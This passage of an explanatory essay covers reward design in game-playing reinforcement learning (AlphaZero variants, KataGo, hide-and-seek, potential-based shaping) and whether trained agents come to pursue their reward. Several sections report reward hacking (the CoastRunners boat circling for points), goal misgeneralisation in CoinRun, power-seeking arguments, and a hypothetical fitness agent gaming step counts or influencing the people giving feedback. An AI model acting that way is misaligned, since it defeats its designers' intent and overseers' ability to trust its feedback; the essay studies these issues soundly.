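| Pawn-back | Pawns can move back one square | 91.6% | 99.0% | 2.65 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can move sideways one square | 88.2% | 98.0% | 1.8 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces | 87.8% | 98.1% | 3.10 | 5.34 | 9.42 |

Piece values changed most when pawns were most mobile. In Pawn-sideways chess, a knight is worth less than two pawns, and AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, usually a bad trade in classical chess. The reward was the same, so the knight's lower value must have come from the new rules.

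The style of play changed too. Vladimir Kramnik, who studied the games, found some of the patterns in Pawn-sideways chess quite "alien". Players normally try to create permanent weaknesses in the opponent's pawn formation, but this is impossible when pawns can move sideways to repair it. In Torpedo chess, getting a pawn past the enemy pawns became very important, because it could then reach the far side of the board and become a queen before anyone stopped it. Without castling, both kings were often exposed, and the players attacked and counterattacked at the same time. Retreating is usually defensive, but in Pawn-back chess it let players push their pawns forward earlier, because they could bring them back later.

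A rule change can also make a particular opening much weaker. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* reports games from the Chigorin Defence, a slightly dubious opening for Black, with 1,000 games each for classical chess and every variant except Pawn one square, which forbids the opening's two-square pawn moves. White won 197 of the 1,000 games under classical rules and 720 of the 1,000 in Pawn-sideways chess.

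Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero could settle on different replies to the same opening when they trained it several times on the same rules. Tomašev and colleagues had no outside opponents for testing the variants, so they had to assume that all the versions were about equally strong. AlphaZero drew more often in every variant when it had more time, so Torpedo chess may also be a draw with perfect play but harder to play well.

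The stalemate variant has the same legal moves as classical chess, so for the learning program only the reward changes. Stalemate, which earns both players 0 in classical chess, now earns one player +1 and the other −1. This had little effect on most of the game. The KL divergence between the classical network's choices over the first 20 moves (ten by each side) and those of the variant's network was 2.59, compared with 11.89 for Torpedo and 24.23 for Pawn-sideways. Kramnik thought the change mainly affected certain endgames. According to *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same experiment, the variant produced 2.4% fewer draws than classical chess at one second per move and 0.8% fewer at one minute.

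This is probably because a strong defender can usually avoid stalemate. If stalemate occurs in 2% of games, raising its value from 0 to 1 adds only 0.02 to the attacker's expected return, unless the attacker can make it happen more often. In the faster games of this variant, AlphaZero won 37.2% of the decisive ones by stalemate, but that figure is inflated because it often chose stalemate when it could just as well have given checkmate.

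### Winning by half a point

Every game of Go ends with a score, so a system could be rewarded for its margin of victory instead of just for winning. AlphaGo's reward did not depend on the margin. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The Tom's Hardware article *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player* reports Demis Hassabis's explanation that AlphaGo prioritized winning over winning by a lot.

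Professionals sometimes criticised the moves AlphaGo played when it was ahead. Younggil An called its move 80 in the first game against Lee Sedol "slack", meaning that it gained too little. Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing complications to reduce the risk of losing. If so, the move was good by the standard of AlphaGo's reward. A program that ignores the margin can also waste points for no benefit, since a move that loses five points is as good as any other if the win is certain either way. These two explanations are hard to tell apart without knowing the program's estimates for the alternative moves.

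The margin also makes no difference to a program that is losing. In its fourth game against Lee, AlphaGo made several threats that he could easily refute, and some of them lost points. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* links this to AlphaGo optimising its chance of winning. Once every move seems likely to lose, giving up more points barely lowers that chance.

Chess has no final score, but AlphaZero behaved similarly there. In Self-capture chess, it occasionally captured its own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning. Its reward had no discount, so a slow win was worth as much as a quick one.

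Rewarding the margin itself would cause a different problem. Suppose that move A wins by 0.5 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 0.5, while move B wins by 30.5 points 40% of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5. The expected margins are

A: 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4

B: 0.4 × 30.5 − 0.6 × 10.5 = 5.9

*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) argues against using the raw score as the reward, because a program that maximised its average margin would choose a move that loses most games if the occasional wins were large enough. It proposes maximising the chance of winning after adding an imaginary bonus or penalty to the score, so that a program that is ahead still has a reason to extend its lead.

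KataGo instead adds a small score term to the value of winning. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, wanted it to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. Its search maximises the sum of the result, +1 or −1, and

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

where x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network expects at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. The weight c was 0.5 at first and later 0.4. Because the arctangent flattens out, each extra point is worth less than the one before, and the whole term always stays between −c and c.

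On a full-size board, with c at 0.4, finishing five points better than expected adds about 0.066. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning adds 0.02, so KataGo would accept a chance of winning about 3 percentage points lower for those five points. But it would still choose move A in the example above. If x₀ is 0, A is worth about 0.81 and B about −0.17. Any win is worth more than any loss, since a win is worth at least 0.6 and a loss at most −0.6.

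Wu trained shorter runs without various parts of KataGo, but did not test removing the score term from the search. In one of those runs, the network no longer had to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. Learning these predictions had made training about 1.65 times as fast. Wu attributes this to better credit assignment, since the network gets feedback on which part of the board it misjudged. Unlike the score term, these predictions don't change which outcomes the program favors.

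### What a draw is worth

The value of a draw affects how much risk an agent should take. Suppose move A wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, while move B wins 30% and draws 70%. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Value of a draw | Move A | Move B | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 | B |
| −0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 | A |

The rules, the opponent and the chances are the same in both cases. The preference changes when a draw is worth −1/7, or about −0.14, so a fairly small penalty for draws would be enough. Bansal and colleagues treated a draw as a loss for both sides when rewarding their simulated wrestlers. Under that reward, B would be worth only −0.4.

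If both players receive −0.5 for a draw, the game is no longer zero-sum. AlphaZero's search would have to change, because it calculates one player's value by reversing the sign of the other's. Without that change, it would treat a draw worth −0.5 to one player as worth +0.5 to the other.

### A reward for playing differently

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, left the rules of chess alone and rewarded AlphaZero for variety. They trained a team of players that shared one network, with an extra input to tell the network which player it was. One player earned rewards only for results. Each of the others received

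r = (1 − λ) × diversity reward + λ × game result

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the result counts.

The diversity reward is based on where the pieces stand. For each player, the researchers averaged the positions of the pieces over its games, then found the teammate with the most similar average. If a player's king is on a certain square more often than that teammate's, it earns a reward for positions with the king there. This reward is multiplied by

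1 − (d / ℓ)³

where d is the distance between the two averages and ℓ is a target distance. At half the target distance, the factor is 0.875. It falls to 0 at the target and becomes negative beyond it, so the players have no reason to become so different that they play badly.

The players came to prefer different openings, pawn structures and sides of the board for castling. Even so, the best of them was 30 Elo stronger than an ordinary AlphaZero. Choosing which player to use for each opening raised the lead to 50 Elo, an expected score of about 57%. Together, the players also solved more chess puzzles that are difficult for computers.

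There are several strong ways to play chess, and rewarding a program only for winning does not determine which one it learns. But the diversity reward accounts for only part of the gains in strength. Zahavy and colleagues also changed the network and the choice of opponents, and found that teams of players trained from different random starting weights solved more puzzles too.

### Food in hide-and-seek

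Baker and colleagues also tried new rewards in hide-and-seek. In the first variant, they placed five food pellets near the centre of the play area. After the preparation phase, each pellet could earn the hiders +1 per time step, but only while a hider was close enough to see it and the seekers could see no hiders. The hiders learned to build their forts around the food. They ate less while the seekers were getting better at chasing, more after learning to build forts, and more again once they could defend against ramps.

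In the second variant, a pellet disappeared when a hider came close, and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. To keep eating safely, the hiders needed a fort large enough to enclose the whole square. Whether they built one depended on its size:

| Side of the square, as a share of the play area's side | What the hiders learned |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | A large fort, after about 15 billion samples of play |
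| 1/5 | A large fort, after about 45 billion samples |
| 1/4 | A small fort for themselves, ignoring the food |

The reward was the same in all three cases, but enclosing the largest square took more work with the same eight boxes. The hiders may have been unable to build a fort that large, or they may never have discovered it because a half-finished one earned them no extra food. The reward alone would not be enough to predict which of these forts they would build.

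In the third variant, the reward no longer depended on hiding. Fifty pellets lay in the middle of a walled area, and both seekers received +3 whenever one of them collected a pellet. The three hiders received the negative of the seekers' reward. The hiders had 100 time steps to prepare while the seekers could not move, but the hiders could not move in the last 60 of the game's 200 steps.

During the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and built a small fort around them. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close the fort once its teammates were out of the way. Baker and colleagues called this behaviour "completely surprising"; they had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much food as possible.

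Enclosing the seekers is an efficient way for the hiders to earn the reward, because two seekers take up much less space than fifty scattered pellets and can be enclosed with fewer boxes. The researchers had pictured the hiders protecting the food, but the reward depended only on how much of it the seekers collected.

This game also had a small penalty for hiders that went too close to the walls after the preparation phase. Baker and colleagues tried removing the penalty and applying it throughout the game, and the hiders still learned to trap the seekers in both cases. Without the penalty, they learned in half the time the original game took, and one hider stayed inside with the seekers. With the penalty throughout, learning took twice as long as in the original, and the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers away.

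### Changes that leave the best strategy alone

Some changes to a reward can't affect which strategy is best. The simplest is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. If a win is worth 10 instead of 1 and a loss −10 instead of −1, every expected return is ten times as large and the strategies rank in the same order. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that this holds when the reward is the only thing the agent maximises. The training loss in AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also included an entropy term, so multiplying the reward by ten would have made varied behaviour count for relatively less.

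Adding the same number to the reward at every step can change how an agent plays. If each move in a game earned an extra 0.01, an agent would have a reason to make the game last longer.

A more useful safe change is *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. The designers choose a function Φ, the potential, that gives every situation a number, for example an estimate of how promising it is. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

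F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. The agent gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls.

To see why this leaves the best strategy unchanged, add up the extra rewards over an episode of three steps, discounting them as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels out. For an episode of T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential of every final situation is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the episode started, so every strategy's return shifts by the same amount. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this preserves the ranking of all strategies. In a game, the same cancellation happens for each player, so a player's best reply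 to any given opponent also stays the same.

Suppose that in tic-tac-toe the potential Φ is 0.5 while X holds the centre and the game is still going, and 0 otherwise, with no discount. X earns 0.5 for taking the centre and loses it when the game ends. X would keep an ordinary bonus of 0.5, so a draw with the centre would be worth 0.5 instead of 0. As in the example with the two moves, changing the value of a draw can change which move is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the potential has to be zero at the end of an episode for this reason.

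Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If an added reward does not have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which none of the best strategies with the added reward are best under the original reward alone. The added reward may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designers would need to know something about that game to be sure.

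The guarantee covers the best strategy, but training may not find that strategy. A good potential can greatly speed up learning, and a bad one can slow it down. In principle, shaping could help a StarCraft II agent learn to use aircraft that it would otherwise have abandoned, without changing whether aircraft are worth building.

### Rewards that the agent keeps

OpenAI Five's reward resembled potential-based shaping because it was based on changes in things such as gold and health, but it did not meet several of the proof's conditions. It did not subtract the heroes' accumulated gains at the end of the game. It also shrank most rewards as the game went on, so losing something late did not fully cancel the reward for gaining it early. The lane penalty grew with every second a hero spent in the wrong lane, and returning to the right one did not reverse it.

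As a result, the reward could in principle rank strategies in the wrong order. Suppose one strategy wins 80% of games without any lead in gold. Winning is worth 5 and losing −5, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5, or 3. Another wins only 60% of games, but always builds the 11% lead in income that earlier added about 4.1 to the reward over 40 minutes. Its expected reward is 1 from wins and losses plus 4.1 from income, or 5.1, before any discounting. In practice, a team with more gold usually wins more often, which is why the reward worked as well as it did.

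The standard example of a reward that did not work comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. People play it to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. OpenAI reported in 2016 that it had trained an agent on these points, assuming that they would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing its turns to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

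Both the reward and the environment contributed to this result. The designers meant the targets to encourage progress, but the reward made hitting them the goal. Because the targets reappeared, the boat could hit more of them by circling than by racing. If each target had worked only once, the same reward might have produced a boat that finished the course.

Potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive to circle. If the potential measured progress along the course, the boat would gain reward on the way forward and lose it on the way back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that individual moves around a loop can still earn a positive reward, but no strategy can raise its total discounted return by circling.

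## Whether an agent trained to win has winning as its goal

The boat in *CoastRunners* earned more points by circling than by racing, but its score isn't enough to tell whether it was pursuing points, the targets, or nothing at all. In the strict sense, an agent has a *goal* only if it represents some outcome and chooses the actions it expects to produce that outcome, even when these differ from the actions that worked before.

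Two well-known arguments are that a simple reward leads to intelligent behaviour and that rewarding an agent for winning leads it to want to win.

### From a simple reward to many abilities

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, suggest that maximising reward is enough to produce most of the abilities that people associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. A kitchen robot that earned rewards only for cleanliness, for example, would have to recognise dirt and learn to handle dishes. The argument has three premises:

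1. A single number can express whatever an agent needs to achieve.
2. In a rich environment, an agent needs many abilities to earn a lot of reward.
3. A good enough learner will find behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

If all three are true, a simple reward in a rich environment will produce an agent with many abilities.

Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reject the premise about a single number. They argue that an agent with several needs should keep a separate reward for each. Silver, Singh and colleagues had anticipated this, and wrote that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. But a weighted sum does not always work. Suppose an animal can find 10 units of food and no water, 10 units of water and no food, or 4 units of each. If food has a weight of w and water a weight of 1 − w, the three options are worth

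10w, 10(1 − w) and 4

At least one of the first two values is always 5 or more, so the animal never chooses the balanced option, even if it needs both food and water to survive. A reward equal to the smaller of the two amounts solves the problem, because the options are then worth 0, 0 and 4. A single reward number is enough in this example, but the designers have to know how the two needs combine.

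*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that a reward that depends only on the current situation and action cannot express some tasks. Suppose a guard should keep walking around a building, either always clockwise or always anticlockwise. If both routes earn the highest possible return from every point, then a step either way is equally good everywhere, so a guard who paces back and forth in one spot would earn the highest return too. A reward that took the guard's earlier steps into account could rule this out. According to the paper, however, rewards based on the whole history are probably impractical to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly.

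Neither objection matters much for chess or Go, where +1 for a win expresses the task exactly.

A rich environment doesn't require complex strategies if there is an easier way to earn the reward. In hide-and-seek, the hiders who ran away forever behind a wall needed neither forts nor teamwork until the researchers closed off the play area. In self-play, opponents also close off easy solutions, but only the ones they find.

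The premise about the learner is the most doubtful, because training may not find a policy that earns a lot of reward even if one exists. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II, so a network of that kind can represent a policy that usually wins. Yet when DeepMind trained an agent from random weights, without human data and with the same game result as its reward, the agent could barely beat an opponent that did nothing. Similarly, amateur Go players can defend against the ring attack, but nine rounds of training against attackers did not teach KataGo a reliable defence.

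The hypothesis is hard to test because any failure could be the learner's fault. Its supporters can reply, perhaps correctly, that these learners were not good enough. Roitblat makes a similar complaint in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calling the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and saying that its supporters only show that known solutions are consistent with it. Wang's review of *Reward is Enough* quotes the more cautious wording that agents "could learn" these abilities, which AlphaZero supports for chess. A prediction about a new task would have to specify the learner, the environment and the amount of experience in advance.

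### From a reward for winning to a desire to win

Even if a reward is enough to produce a strong player, it doesn't follow that the player wants to win. That conclusion needs a different argument:

1. Training rewarded the agent for winning.
2. Training strengthened whatever earned the reward.
3. An agent that reliably achieves something in many situations is trying to achieve it.

People draw two conclusions from this. One is that the agent wants to win, and the other is that it wants the reward itself.

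The premise about the reward is true of AlphaZero, only partly true of OpenAI Five, which had 20 other entries in its reward, and false of the hide-and-seek agents, whose game had no winner. The premise about reliable achievement is weaker than it looks, because several kinds of agent would behave identically in training. In tic-tac-toe, one agent might try to win, another might try to earn reward, and a third might just have good habits, such as building forks. Changing the situation could separate them:

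| Situation | Seeks wins | Seeks reward | Follows habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | Builds a fork | Builds a fork | Builds a fork |
| A switch gives the reward for a win without one | Ignores the switch | Uses the switch | Ignores the switch |
| Completing a line now loses, and the reward follows the new rule | Avoids completing a line | Avoids completing a line | Builds a fork |

These tests work only if the agent knows what the switch does and that the rule has changed. The researchers would also have to stop training first, since any of the three agents could learn new behaviour from new rewards.

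Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against the idea that agents want reward. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward.

Turner's argument depends on how training uses the reward. In a policy gradient method, the reward affects the weights only through the estimate of how good each action was. If that estimate is positive, the update makes the action more likely and strengthens whatever computation in the network produced it. That computation may predict the reward, but it may just as well apply a rule such as "attack when the enemy is weak". The update strengthens both equally if they lead to the same action.

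On this view, the *CoastRunners* boat's circling is not evidence of a desire for points, because a habit of steering towards the nearest target could produce the same behavior as trying to raise its score.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his claim to model-free policy gradient methods, in which the agent learns a policy without planning through a model of its environment. These include PPO, the method used to train OpenAI Five. The discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero is an obvious candidate, since its search explicitly looks for moves with a high expected result.

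Critics also point out that a model-free method can produce a network that plans. If predicting reward and choosing actions accordingly worked better than simpler rules, training could strengthen that behavior too. This is a good objection to any claim that reward can never become an agent's goal, though it doesn't show how often that happens. Turner's main point, that the training method alone does not establish that an agent wants reward, still holds.

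The disagreement is partly about two roles the word "reward" can have. In a talk about whether people have anything like a reward function, de Font Reaulx describes a demand that reward provide signals for learning, and another that it be what an agent tries to achieve. A reward can provide a learning signal without being what the trained agent pursues.

### Coins, corners and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested what agents had learned by separating things that always went together in training. Its best-known experiment used *CoinRun*, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

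The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always worked. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but earns little reward because it seems to pursue something other than what the reward was for.

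Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variety reduced it further. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to get coins anywhere in it. *CoinRun (2023)* describes an agent that learned to go for the coin after further training, without reward, in levels where the coin had been moved.

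These results suggest that agents can learn the intended goal when some training examples distinguish it from the wrong one, and one such example in fifty can be enough. But the designers have to know which two goals to separate.

The agent in the original experiment also lacked a single consistent goal. Its value function gave the highest estimates near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. To test whether the policy also aimed for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, although its value function gave a higher estimate for the spot just before it. The policy seemed to pursue "go right", while the value function gave its highest estimates for "be at the wall", and neither goal matched the reward.

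In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases. The target in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the reward did not distinguish between pursuing the colour and pursuing the shape.

An agent can also come to pursue something that was useful only as a means. In *Keys and Chests*, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it had.

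To define goal misgeneralisation more precisely, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path, τ. On one, the agent pursues some reward, though not necessarily the one from training. On the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule in each situation without pursuing anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new situation but

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

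which means that its path is more likely on the first explanation. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was pursuing something when it reliably went to where the goal used to be. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was only 0.07.

This measures whether behaviour looks goal-directed, but it does not show that the network represents the goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. The result also depends on which goals and devices the researchers consider. "Go right" could be a goal in the strict sense, or just a habit that works in many levels.

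### The aim in AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero aims to win in a limited sense, because part of its aim is written into its code. It combines a trained network with a search that its designers wrote. Silver and colleagues explain that this search scores finished games by the rules and favours moves that lead to better scores.

But most simulations stop long before the end of the game, and the network's value estimate then stands in for the result. Suppose someone reversed the scores of finished games in the search, so that giving checkmate counted as a loss, but did not retrain the network. Take a move after which 30% of the simulations end in checkmate for AlphaZero, while the network gives the remaining positions an average value of 0.9. The move's value would change from

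0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93

to

0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.33

A quieter move worth 0.5 would then look better, so near the end of a game the program would start to avoid giving checkmate. In the opening, where hardly any simulations reach the end, it would still head for positions that used to lead to wins. The code determines what the program aims for at the end of the game, while training determines which earlier positions it treats as steps towards that aim.

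This division also helps explain AlphaGo's bad moves after move 78. A search can be directed at winning even when its estimate of how to win is badly mistaken, so these moves don't suggest that the program had stopped trying to win.

There is little reason to say that AlphaZero has reward as its goal. Its search considers only legal moves, so it could not press a switch that gave it reward without a win. In matches after training, the result does not change its weights, but it still plays for a good result because its search still runs.

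AlphaZero doesn't play purely to win, either. In its matches against Stockfish, it resigned if its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%, whereas a player with no other aim would have played on. The designers set this threshold to match the conditions of computer chess tournaments.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network can also learn to look ahead without a separate search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program based on AlphaZero's approach. They switched off its search and examined only the network that suggests moves.

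That network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to find where the network stores information. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it, and White then moves a rook to give checkmate. To choose the knight move for the right reason, the network would have to account for the later rook move.

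Jenner and colleagues found three kinds of evidence that it did:

- **Replacing activations:** They slightly changed each puzzle, for example by removing a piece, and copied the resulting activations for one square into the network while it worked on the original. The square where White's next piece would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one layer reduced the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged only 0.55.
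- **Blocking a connection:** Transformers pass information between squares through *attention heads*, each with a weight for every pair of squares, or 4,096 weights in this network. In one head, setting the single weight that linked White's later move to the first one often did more damage than setting all the other 4,095 to zero.
- **Reading out the next move:** A simple probe predicted where White's next piece would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

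The experiments with activations and connections changed the network's choice by interfering with this information, so they are much better evidence that the network uses it than the probe is. However, Jenner and colleagues looked for one line of play in difficult positions and did not test whether the network compares several lines or looks ahead in ordinary positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this varies greatly with the position.

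This version of Leela learned from self-play only indirectly. It was trained to predict the results of searches run by an earlier version, which did play against itself. Its look-ahead may therefore be a compressed form of what those searches found.

Look-ahead is part of what an agent needs to have a goal, because it lets the agent choose an action for its consequences. Leela's look-ahead makes it hard to explain all of its play as habits that respond only to the current position. But the results of that look-ahead do not always determine the network's move.

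Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final step to the activations after each layer to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, stopping at an earlier layer would have produced the winning move, but the full network played something else. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 of these puzzles, which they call "forgotten", compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

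The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Most of the winning moves were checks or captures, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, yet the network chose a quiet move in 68% of the puzzles. The network also estimates who will win, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after its chosen move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. To test this, they changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference for safe play is sometimes useful.

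When the researchers tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the winning move an average of 93% of its visits, so the training objective was probably not the cause. A more likely explanation is that safe play usually worked in the training games, and the network carried its preference for safe play over to unusual positions where it didn't work.

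The forgotten puzzles resemble the permeable wall in CoinRun, since in both cases the policy acted against the agent's own value estimates. An agent that strictly aimed at winning would presumably choose the move it judged more likely to win. Leela's network has some of the mechanisms for doing this, but it also has habits that can override them. With search switched on, Leela solves many of the forgotten puzzles, because the search examines the consequences of moves and corrects the network's first choice.

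### What OpenAI Five's memory can predict

OpenAI Five did not use search, so any goal it had must have been in the trained network. Because its reward covered gold, health and many other things besides winning, it could have learned to pursue some of those things for their own sake.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI asked whether a hero that attacks a tower has planned to do so or is only dealing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. The team trained small additional networks to predict future events from the agent's memory, a list of 4,096 numbers that it updated at each step. One network predicted who would win, and others predicted which enemy buildings a hero would soon help to destroy. Training the building predictors did not change the agent's network, so they could only use information that was already in its memory.

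An attack that can be predicted from the agent's memory may be part of a plan, but it may also have a simpler explanation. A healthy hero walking towards a weak tower will probably attack it, and an observer could predict this without knowing of any plan. To find out whether a plan causes the attack, researchers would have to change the relevant part of the memory and see whether the hero goes elsewhere, much as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

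The prediction of the winner is even weaker evidence of a goal, because a spectator can predict the winner of a match without caring who wins. OpenAI also trained the agent's network slightly on this prediction, which may have put some of the information in its memory.

A version of Keys and Chests would be a better test. The researchers could put a hero next to the enemy's nearly destroyed main building and a lot of gold that could no longer help either team. A hero that aimed only to win would attack the building immediately. One that collected the gold first would be pursuing something besides the win, although the test would not show whether it valued the gold itself or the reward for collecting it.

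### Why the hiders locked the ramps away

When the hiders in hide-and-seek locked the ramps away, they took control of objects their opponents needed. A more worrying interpretation of this behaviour is that the agents had acquired a drive for control.

There is a theoretical reason to expect agents to gain control even if nobody rewards it. Turner and others, in work cited by Langosco and colleagues, proved that in many environments the best policies for most rewards tend to keep more options open. This kind of control helps with many different goals, because an agent that can still reach many outcomes is more likely to be able to reach whichever one earns the most reward.

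But the theorem covers only the best policies, and training may find others. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner later wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" proving such theorems because he had assumed that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. Someone could still argue that training will favour control whenever control earns more reward, but they would need evidence about trained agents.

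The evidence from hide-and-seek suggests that the hiders learned each new kind of locking as a means of protecting their reward. They locked the ramps away only after the seekers had begun to climb into their forts, and locked all the boxes only after the seekers had begun to surf on them. A general drive for control should have led them to lock things earlier, since they already knew how to lock boxes.

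A means can still turn into a habit that outlasts its purpose, as the keys did. One could test this by putting trained hiders in a game with no seekers, or with seekers that could not climb, and leaving the ramps out:

- If the hiders left the ramps alone, they would be locking them only when it helped.
- If they locked the ramps but ignored unfamiliar objects that were just as useful, they would have a habit specific to ramps.
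- If they also secured unfamiliar objects that could give them or others more options, a drive for control would become more plausible.

The hiders would need to be able to tell that the seekers were absent or could not climb. Otherwise, locking the ramps might be a sensible precaution.

### Rewards outside games

In *The Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, predict that future AI systems will learn mainly from their own experience, as AlphaZero did. They propose basing rewards on measurable effects in the world. For example, a system that helps someone get fitter could learn from the person's heart rate, sleep and number of steps. Human feedback would help determine which measurements count, and could be used to correct the reward if it began to cause harm.

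The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement learning agents, less like today's language models than like MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game and plans with it. But he strongly disagrees that making such agents follow instructions or care about human welfare is straightforward.

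In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes two ways this can go wrong. The first is that the reward function programmers write may not capture what they mean. The fitness system could raise the step count by persuading its user to shake the step counter, much as the boat hit targets without finishing the race. The second is goal misgeneralisation. Even if the measurements were perfect, the system could learn to pursue something that only coincided with fitness in training, as the coin had coincided with the end of the level.

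Turner's argument is less reassuring here than for OpenAI Five. MuZero's model predicts rewards, and it searches for actions that lead to high predicted returns. An agent of this type acting in the real world could consider actions that affect the measurements or the people giving feedback, whereas AlphaZero could consider only legal moves.

Human feedback would probably catch some of these problems, but an agent rewarded for good feedback could learn to influence the person giving it. In CoinRun, a few corrective examples were enough because the researchers knew to separate the coin from the end of the level. With a system that acts in the world, researchers might not know which goals to separate until the system had already pursued the wrong one.

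## Outcome rewards and self-play in language models

Silver and Sutton were writing about future systems, but developers already train language models with rewards much like AlphaZero's. A *language model* is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Developers call this stage *pretraining* and the result a *base model*. They can then reward the model for solving a maths problem or winning a game. These rewards can be as simple and sparse as AlphaZero's, but this training starts from the base model rather than from random weights.

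### Elicitation and acquisition

Training can improve a model in two ways. *Elicitation* makes an ability it already has more reliable, while *acquisition* adds a new one.

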